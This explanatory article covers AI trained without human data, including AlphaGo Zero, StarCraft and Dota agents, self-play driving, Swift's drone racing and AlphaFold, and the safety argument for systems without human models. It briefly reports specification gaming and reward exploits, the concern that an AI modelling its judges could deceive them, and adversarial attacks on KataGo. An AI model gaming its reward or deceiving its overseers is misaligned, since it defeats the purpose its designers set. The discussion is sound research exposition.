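# AI Trained Without Human Data: What It Costs in Capability and What It Gains in Safety

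## What counts as training without human data, and why it was proposed

Most AI systems in use today learned from records of what people said and did. A chatbot, for example, runs on a language model, a program that produces text a small piece at a time and is trained on a very large amount of human writing. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it trained its Claude Fable 5 model on publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which software generates.

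DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go and gave it only the rules. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days, and then beat an earlier DeepMind program 100 games to 0. That earlier program had first trained on the moves of human experts and had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) concluded that a program could reach superhuman strength without human examples, and that it ended up stronger than programs that had started from them.

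*Human data* is any record of human behaviour that developers use for training, such as text, game records, demonstrations or ratings. *Training from scratch* starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and uses no human data at any stage. Some AI safety researchers have suggested building advanced AI this way, or confining it to science and mathematics, so that it knows too little about people to deceive or manipulate them.

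### How these systems learn

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, uses this vocabulary for both the older chess programs and AlphaGo.

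AlphaGo Zero received a reward of +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it, and nothing for any move along the way. A signal like this, which depends only on the result, is an *outcome reward*. The alternative is *process feedback*, which depends on how the system reached its result and which people usually have to provide. Reinforcement learning can still rely on human data; chatbot developers use it, for example, but much of the reward comes from people's ratings of the chatbot's answers.

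In *self-play*, a system improves by playing against copies of itself, or by setting tasks for them. This is attractive because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the two stay matched in skill from beginner to expert. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that the training therefore produces its own curriculum.

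By contrast, a language model's first and largest training stage, *pretraining*, uses human text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The training procedure then raises the probability of the piece the writer used. (It minimises the average of −log p(next piece | preceding text).) Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use enormous amounts of it. What a person writes next depends on what that person knows, wants and feels, so a model that predicts text well also learns a great deal about people.

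Developers then refine the pretrained model in further stages, called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly centre on these stages. Some of them need no new human data, which has made the phrase "without human data" less precise than it was when it mostly referred to AI trained to play board games.

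### No human data, no human model, no people in the task

Strictly, "trained without human data" describes how a system was trained. This is easily confused with two other properties, that the finished system contains no human model and that no people take part in its job. A *human model* is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Any one of the three properties can hold while the other two fail.

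A system can learn without human data and still work with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as much tomato soup as they can. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and kept copies from the beginning, middle and end of training so that the pool included both weak and strong players. They then trained one more agent to do as well as possible with every partner in the pool. Neither stage used human data. In an online study with 114 participants, this final agent scored higher with human partners than an agent that had practised with an imitation of human players, and the participants preferred it. Its ability to adjust to unfamiliar partners at least partly replaced the need for a model of human play.

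A noise filter in a hearing aid, by contrast, may learn from thousands of hours of recorded speech, and it operates during conversations. But it only separates voices from background noise, and it contains almost nothing that would predict what a speaker wants or will do.

In other cases, only the task is free of people. If someone asks Claude to prove a theorem about prime numbers, the problem doesn't involve people, but Claude learned from human text and can predict a good deal about the person asking.

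AlphaGo Zero comes close to having all three properties, but even it models human players to some extent. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how well its network predicted the moves of human professionals. A network trained on human games predicted them better but played much worse. Still, any strong player can roughly predict other strong players' moves, because a move's quality doesn't depend on who plays it.

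The distinction between human data and human models matters because the safety argument is for building systems that don't model humans, while most of the engineering successes involve training without human data. Leaving out the data can keep a system from forming a human model, but the cooking agents suggest that this is unreliable when the task rewards anticipating a partner.

### How much people still supply

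Systems also differ in how much they take from people. The table runs from the least dependence to the most.

| What the system learns from | Example | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | A program that plays chess or Go | The rules, the scoring, the choice of game |
| A hand-built simulator | A driving program that practises on artificial roads | The simulated world and a more elaborate reward |
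| Measurements of nature | A program that predicts the shapes of proteins | Experiments, instruments, the choice of what to measure |
| A human library of formal mathematics | A program that searches for proofs | Definitions, theorems and proofs in a language that a computer can check |
| A pretrained language model that makes its own tasks | A model that sets itself programming problems and solves them | All the text used in pretraining, and a way to check answers |
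| Human text and ratings | A chatbot | Text, demonstrations and judgments of quality |

A *simulator* is a program that computes what happens next in an artificial world when the system acts. A *formal environment*, such as a proof checker, is a setting in which a program decides exactly whether an answer is correct. Training from scratch can use rules, simulators and measurements of nature. The library of formal mathematics is human data because people wrote it, even if it has little to do with their daily lives.

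A pretrained model that makes its own tasks is the case most likely to be mistaken for training without human data. Its later training may use no outside examples, but the model could not have set itself sensible problems without first training on human text. *Zero-data post-training* is the accurate name, since the "zero" applies only to the last stage.

Even a program given only the rules of a game relies on some human input. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what was built into AlphaZero, a single method applied to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The program had the exact rules, which it used to work out where possible moves would lead and to score finished games. The network's inputs and outputs were arranged to match the grid of the board. The designers used the typical number of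 legal moves to set the amount of randomness in the program's exploration, and the typical length of a game to decide when to stop a chess or shogi game and call it a draw.

AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, had a little more help, because its training used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Its designers also had to choose a scoring rule, since the traditional human ones are not well defined for a game that stops before the players have settled their borders. None of this is a record of human play, so the claim of no human data stands, although people chose the game and made winning the goal.

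That last decision, trivial in a board game, is harder in driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. They used no human driving data, and the policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. But the team did supply eight maps and write a reward with separate terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and with penalties for running red lights and stop signs. Stop signs are a human convention, and a program could not learn what they mean through practice if its reward ignored them.

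Researchers disagree about how much of a concession this is. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and describe this way of working as labour-intensive and brittle. Later work gives this criticism some support. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that built on Gigaflow's ideas but performed worse than Gigaflow, probably in part because they ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights. The exploit is an example of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

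Human customs can also enter training through data. Cornelisse and colleagues reduced the reward to +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, then trained a policy by self-play with a penalty that pulled it towards a small network that imitates human drivers. Thirty minutes of recorded human driving was enough to make that network useful, while the self-play used roughly 60 years of simulated experience. In tests among vehicles that replayed the paths of real traffic, the policy caused collisions at a rate of 2.1% when trained without human data and 0.7% when trained with the half hour of recordings. By the strict definition, this system no longer counts as trained without human data, though its training is still much closer to Gigaflow's than to a chatbot's.

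### The safety proposal

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued on safety grounds for avoiding human models. Much of the research on making advanced AI safe took the opposite approach. Because human values are hard to write down, researchers wanted AI systems to learn them from what people say, do and approve of, which means deliberately building human models. Kumar and Garrabrant worried, among other things, that a system with a good model of its human judges could more easily fool them. The *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research organisation, repeated their call to begin prioritising "approaches that work well in the absence of human models".

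They were thinking more of practical work than of theory, and wrote that an AI trained in a software-generated virtual environment seems significantly less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. They did not consider their arguments decisive, and they conceded that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who designed it.

They also thought developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. The half hour of driving data looks like the kind of middle course this advice rules out, although a model of how people steer is very different from a model of what they can be persuaded to believe.

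*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a more specific design called *STEM AI*. Its developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a neural network, to make sure that the system was not modeling anything else. This definition does not exclude human data. Physics problems written in English are human text, and a system could learn something from them about the people who wrote them. STEM AI gives the system tasks that are not about people, and relies on the inspection to detect anything the system still learns about them.

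Hubinger assessed all 11 proposals for usefulness as well as safety, because doing nothing is also quite safe but does not help. Two of the tests concern usefulness. The first, *training competitiveness*, is whether a way of building AI is efficient enough for a leading developer to adopt it and keep its lead. A method that produced an excellent general assistant at a hundred times the usual cost would fail this test. The second, *performance competitiveness*, is whether the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI to do. AlphaGo Zero took only three days to train, but it would fail this test because it can only play Go. Hubinger saw performance competitiveness as one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI.

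AlphaGo Zero is also about as unlikely to manipulate anyone as an AI system can be. People disagree about how much of that safety would remain in a system that could do far more than play a board game, and whether it would be worth the capability given up to get it.

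## Self-play in games with fixed rules

The strongest evidence that an AI system can excel without human data comes from games. AlphaGo Zero is still the clearest example, and its training method was simple.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network, which evaluated a Go position in a single pass, with a search that looked ahead. The network took in the current position s and the seven positions before it. It produced two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ is the network's weights. The first, p, was a list of 362 move probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, was a number between −1 and +1 that predicted the result for the player about to move.

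The weights started out random, so at first both outputs were useless. Training improved them by repeating a cycle of searching, playing and learning.

The search ran before every move and explored 1,600 possible continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. At each point in a continuation, it followed the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + U(a). Q(a) was the average of the network's predictions for the positions that the search had already reached through that move. U(a) was a bonus for moves that the network rated highly but the search had rarely tried:

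U(a) = k · p_a · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

Here k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the search reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the search updated the averages along the path to it. The search visited moves more often if their evaluations stayed high. It then turned the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favoured much stronger moves than p did.

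The program chose its move using π, switched sides and searched again until the game ended and the rules determined the winner. For every position in the game it recorded z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training procedure then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss over positions from recent games:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. For a position the network valued at v = 0.6, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 if the player to move lost and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if that player won.

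The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. Suppose the search gave 80% of its visits to a move to which the network had assigned a probability of 10%. That move adds −0.8 × log 0.1, or about 1.84, to the loss. Raising the network's probability to 80% would reduce this to about 0.18.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, c = 0.0001. It penalises large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising individual games.

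AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games but avoided repeating its mistakes because its search played better than its network. If the network rated a move highly but the move had a strong reply, the search could find the reply and shift its visits to other moves. Training then taught the network to recognize the weakness without searching, so the next search started from better guesses and could use its 1,600 continuations on harder problems. The actual game results z also corrected the network's predictions of the winner, which the search relied on.

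Silver and colleagues rated the final version's network at 3,055 Elo by itself and at 5,185 with the search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

The program could still learn only from positions that came up in its games, so its designers added random noise to the search and made the first 30 moves of each game less predictable. They also tested each new network against the current best one over 400 games, and used the new network to generate further games only if it won more than 55% of the test games.

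### How much human games would have helped

The network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games shows what human data would have added. It had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's network and learned from games played on an online Go server. It played better at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network was modestly better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3% right against 49.0%, but worse at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.207 against 0.177.

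AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, 100–0, but a better network design probably explains much of the gap in strength. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, the new one was roughly 1,200 Elo points stronger. The strongest AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind (2017) instead explained AlphaGo Zero's greater strength by saying that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

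AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same design and self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and had some hand-written Go features. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. Because AlphaGo Master also had hand-written features, it is hard to say whether the human games held it back, but they clearly gave it no lasting advantage.

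AlphaGo Zero became superhuman through self-play, but it learned Go in a different order than people do. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to favor previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that can run across the whole board and that beginners learn in their first lessons.

AlphaZero, the version for chess, shogi and Go, defeated a world-champion program in each game. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, did not need the exact rules to look ahead. It converted the position into a list of numbers, learned to predict how a move would change them, and used them to predict good moves, rewards and the final outcome. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned to play Atari video games. But to learn the effects of the rules, it still had to practise on a working copy of each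 game, which supplied the legal moves and the scores.

### Where starting from scratch became expensive

Two video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2, proved much harder than Go. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight to destroy a structure in the other team's base. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2.

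The table compares these games with chess and Go. Its figures come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

| Game | Decisions in a typical game | Choices at each decision | What a player sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | About 35 | Everything |
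| Go | 150 | About 250 | Everything |
| Dota 2 | About 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | The area near its own team |
| StarCraft II | Thousands | About 10²⁶ | The area near its own units |

These differences make useful behaviour hard to find by chance. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but to benefit, the program must construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them well, over thousands of steps. A half-finished attempt makes it more likely to lose, so training discourages it. As a rough illustration, if a plan needs 20 correct choices in a row and a beginner has a 1 in 10 chance of making each one, the plan will succeed once in 10²⁰ tries.

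Long games also make it difficult to tell which of several thousand decisions led to a win. When some information is hidden, a program can't simply search ahead, because it doesn't know the full position. Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five used the tree search that had given AlphaGo Zero a better move to imitate at every turn.

DeepMind dealt with this by using human data. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone placed it above 84% of human players. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which penalized it for straying too far from the imitation and, in some games, rewarded it for following a sequence of buildings and units that a person had used. The full system reached the top league and ranked above 99.8% of players.

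Vinyals and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving out parts of this. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" and "Elite" computer opponents score 418 and 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 |
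| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was weaker than the "Very Easy" opponent. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning also appeared only when the penalty kept human strategies in use throughout training. The tests used one map, one pairing of the game's three factions and a small fraction of the full training budget. Leaving out human data greatly weakened the program at that budget, but this doesn't prove that StarCraft II requires such data.

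Even with human data, ordinary self-play had a weakness in StarCraft II. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a program that always trains against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents, some to beat every opponent and others, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the rest. The league also kept frozen copies of past agents as opponents, which brought the total to almost 900 players. Training took 44 days and used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for each of the 12 agents. The league began only with agents that had learned from human games (DeepMind, 2019).

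By contrast, OpenAI's designers put much of their own knowledge of Dota 2 into the reward for OpenAI Five, though the system used almost no human data. A win was worth 5 points to each hero on the team, but the heroes also received points for collecting gold, gaining experience and destroying towers. They lost points for dying or for spending time in the wrong part of the map. Hand-written rules determined which items the heroes bought and which abilities they improved. The only human data was a record of which items people usually bought, which the team used to vary the purchases during training. OpenAI Five also played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes.

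In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues tested a reward based only on winning and losing. The program learned to beat a simple hand-written opponent, but much more slowly than with the detailed reward. Hand-chosen rewards provided some of the guidance that AlphaStar got from human replays, because they gave the program credit for worthwhile intermediate steps. The detailed reward in Gigaflow, the driving simulator, made up for missing human data in the same way.

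OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing over ten months, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a whole day. According to OpenAI, this gave it around 45,000 years of play. Some of that computing went into working out how to train the agent. When Berner and colleagues trained a new agent with the final settings, the training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new agent beat the original in over 98% of games.

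OpenAI Five defeated the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, which showed that self-play could master a long game with hidden information, though training was expensive and the reward included human guidance. DeepMind's later program DeepNash learned Stratego, a board game in which players can't identify each other's pieces, by self-play and without human games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Hidden information and a huge number of possible games evidently don't make human data necessary by themselves. StarCraft II adds a vast choice of actions and long preparations that help only once complete.

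### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

In theory, idealised self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go means a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops well short of this, and for several years nobody knew by how much. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

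The team trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position. Because KataGo stayed fixed, the adversary could focus on one opponent's mistakes, unlike in ordinary self-play, where both sides improve together.

The first successful trick made KataGo pass too early and lose under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and finding it took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it completely.

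The second attack was more serious. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. For most of a losing game, KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

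The adversary lost to human amateurs, but people could copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The same researcher also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the method against several other leading Go programs.

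KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. The original adversary then won almost no games. But after further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested three stronger defences. The first was the extra training in later versions of KataGo, which covered many more such positions. For the second, they put their own copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of new or retrained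 adversaries against each defence.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
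| The same defence | Long ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the version with nine rounds of practice, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Even so, KataGo repeatedly learned to handle the particular rings it had met but failed on others that looked much the same to a person, whereas human players can explain to a novice in a few words how to defend against such rings.

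In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones and then could not take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained on millions of games under this exact rule, and its network received an input that marked the forbidden moves, but it still could not apply the rule properly in an unusual situation.

The likely explanation is that such situations rarely arise in self-play. KataGo trains against copies of itself that have the same blind spot, so neither side sets the trap or learns to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues consider this a probable cause, since the transformer was vulnerable too, but they add that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. The experiments don't show that human data would have prevented the vulnerability. Image classifiers and language models, which learn from human data, also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead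 them.

A high average win rate is therefore poor evidence of how a system will behave when someone is looking for its weaknesses. OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing to 29 teams. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these flaws in KataGo even though it had been in wide public use since 2019, so four days of open play was a weak test of OpenAI Five.

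Later research has looked for faster ways to find such failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a trained agent does badly, without first training an adversary. This helps developers find flaws, but the Go experiments suggest that fixing them may not protect the agent against new variations of the same flaws.

### The conditions for successful self-play

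Silver and colleagues said their method was most directly suited to zero-sum games in which both players can see the whole position. Three features of these games did most to make self-play practical.

Exact rules let AlphaGo Zero try out any continuation without error and ensured that it practiced the same game it would play in a match. Having rules that stayed the same also mattered. While OpenAI was training its Dota 2 agent, the publisher changed the game from time to time, once shortly before the match against the world champions, and OpenAI was also changing its own software. The team had to adapt the partly trained network more than twenty times in ten months, and the result was weaker than an agent later trained from the start on the final version.

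Trials also have to be fast and harmless. A person who played ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero played in three days of training. The program could lose half of its games without harming anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that its methods could need too much experience to be practical outside a game or a simulation.

Finally, there has to be a clear winner. The result z was easy to obtain without a human judge, and matches between old and new versions showed whether training was working. Because the games were competitive, a copy of the program was also a suitable opponent. A copy is less suitable as a training partner for a game where the program has to cooperate with people. Anyone training a system to write essays or business plans this way would first have to decide what counts as winning.

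## Learning in simulators and from measurements of nature

A robot that learned to walk the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go would fall over millions of times and would break long before it walked well. Engineers therefore usually train robots in a simulator first. But unlike the rules of a board game, a simulator only approximates how air, motors and friction behave, so a policy that does well in it may fail on a real machine, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

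### How a policy learns in a simulator

A simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it holds a state, such as a drone's position, speed and orientation. The policy receives the state, or the part that the drone's sensors could measure, and chooses an action, such as how much thrust to apply. The simulator uses physics equations to compute the next state, and a formula that the designers wrote turns the result into a reward. The rest of the training works as it does in a game.

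Unfortunately, training favours anything that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that only works because the simulator is wrong. The simulated score J of a policy π is its real score plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + ε(π)

A search for the highest simulated score tends to find policies with a large positive error ε. Suppose a simulated drone's motors respond slightly too quickly. A wide turn takes 2.0 seconds both in the simulator and in reality. A tighter turn takes 1.8 seconds in the simulator, but the real motors respond too late and the drone hits a gate. Training will produce the tighter turn because it is faster in the simulator.

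Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected real cases of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a program was supposed to learn to brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Instead, it applied a force so large that the number overflowed the memory set aside for it. The simulator recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

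Engineers can reduce such errors by measuring the real machine and correcting the simulator. They can also use *domain randomisation*, which means training a network in many different versions of the simulator so that the real world looks like one more version. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

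The same idea works for physics. Let ξ stand for properties such as mass, friction and motor delay. The simulator draws new values of ξ for each practice run, and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

maximise over π: E_ξ [ E_{π,ξ} [r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] ]

If the motor delay changes from run to run, the tighter turn sometimes ends in a crash, so its average reward falls below the wide turn's. Many of these policies also have a memory, which lets them adjust to how the robot has responded so far.

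Randomisation still requires measurements. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains, engineers usually first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, so that the random versions cover what the robot will meet. If the range of random versions is too narrow, it may leave out real conditions, and if it is too wide, the policy is trained for conditions that never occur, which tends to make it slow and cautious. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes earlier work that used real data to adjust the range until the policy behaved similarly in the simulator and on the robot.

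### Swift, a drone that beat human champions

In drone racing, pilots watch through an onboard camera as they fly small aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres per hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Swift that raced against three human champions. The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. Swift used only the sensors and computer on board, and its drone matched the pilots' drones in weight, shape and propulsion.

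The policy received 31 numbers at each step. Fifteen described the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, twelve gave the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four repeated the previous action. The policy output four numbers: the total thrust and the speed of rotation around each of three axes. It was a tiny network, with two layers of 128 units.

The reward had four parts:

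r = r_progress + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash

The drone earned r_progress for getting closer to the next gate and r_view for keeping the gate in front of its camera, which made its position estimate more accurate. r_smooth discouraged abrupt commands. A crash subtracted 5 points and ended the run. Like the reward for OpenAI Five, this reward credited intermediate steps.

A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The resulting policy then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds, with help from an external camera system that measured the drone's true position. The team used the recording of this flight to correct the simulator in two ways.

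Swift's estimate of its position drifted during fast flight, partly because of motion blur, and the drift differed from run to run. The team modelled it with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that could generate many plausible patterns of error. The errors in the simulated forces were more repeatable, so the simulator corrected them using the average error from the five most similar moments in the recording. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of flying and correcting made almost no difference.

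The system depended on measurements more than the 50 seconds suggest, because the simulator's aerodynamics already came from real flights, including flights on the same track. The table shows where the system's main parts came from.

| Part of the system | Source |
|---|---|
| Basic equations of flight | Physics, which engineers programmed |
| Air resistance and similar forces | Real flights with precise position tracking |
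| Link between motor commands, battery voltage and motor speed | Logs from the flight controller |
| Racing skill | 120 million simulated steps |
| Corrections for sensor and force errors | About 50 seconds of real flight |
| Track layout and reward | The designers |

Swift's racing policy never imitated a human pilot. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. Some of its advantage was physical. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

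Swift had no information about its opponent. It flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead could slow down and take fewer risks. Four of its ten losses involved a collision with the other drone. A model of the opponent might have prevented some of these collisions, but Swift could beat champions without one because the race depended mostly on flying well.

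In simulated tests, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift, which they had trained without randomising the drone's physics, with a policy that relied on domain randomisation. The randomised policy completed the track under ideal conditions but could not finish a lap once the physics or the sensor errors became realistic. Swift finished in every condition. This comparison favoured Swift, which had trained on real measurements, so the team also gave the other methods the same data on sensor errors. Those methods improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. For a machine at its physical limits, training with a small amount of accurate measurement seems to work better than training with extensive random variation.

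### Fusion plasma and artificial playgrounds

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Its controller has to adjust the magnets constantly or the plasma will touch the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss tokamak. The policy used 92 measurements and issued commands 10,000 times a second. It then controlled the real machine with no further training, holding the plasma in several shapes and also holding two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

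The team varied some physical properties they could not know exactly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. They also designed the training to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. This is a simple defence against a policy that exploits the simulator's errors, but it only works for errors the designers know about. The policy didn't need a model of humans, because plasma responds to magnetic fields and has no beliefs or plans to anticipate.

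Swift and the tokamak controller each learned one job. DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with software-generated landscapes and games, to try to produce more general behaviour. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) describes agents that trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training procedure chose games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final agents could make progress on games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and they often experimented with objects until they reached the goal.

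XLand's designers built every goal from a fixed list of relations, such as one object being near another or one player being able to see another. This let a program check success exactly, but it limited what the agents could learn. They could not learn English, medicine or cookery, because none of these existed in XLand. Some games required agents to anticipate other players' behaviour, but those players were also agents.

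### Learning from proteins and invented tables

AlphaFold learned from measurements of nature, without taking any actions. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained it on structures that scientists had measured over decades, using X-rays and other methods, and collected in the Protein Data Bank.

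AlphaFold also received the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, which contain indirect evidence about a protein's shape. If two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match, so parts that change together are probably close together. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

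The archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold reflects human effort and interests, because scientists chose which proteins to measure and some kinds are much harder to measure than others. But how a protein folds doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so AlphaFold doesn't need a model of people to predict it accurately. This makes AlphaFold a good example of a scientifically valuable system without a human model. Its success is hard to copy because few other fields have such a large and consistent archive of measurements.

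TabPFN trained on artificial data, so it does not need an archive. It predicts missing values in tables. For example, if a column in a table of materials is filled in for only some rows, TabPFN can use those rows to predict the rest. Conventional methods train a new model for each table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) instead trained one network on around 130 million program-generated tables.

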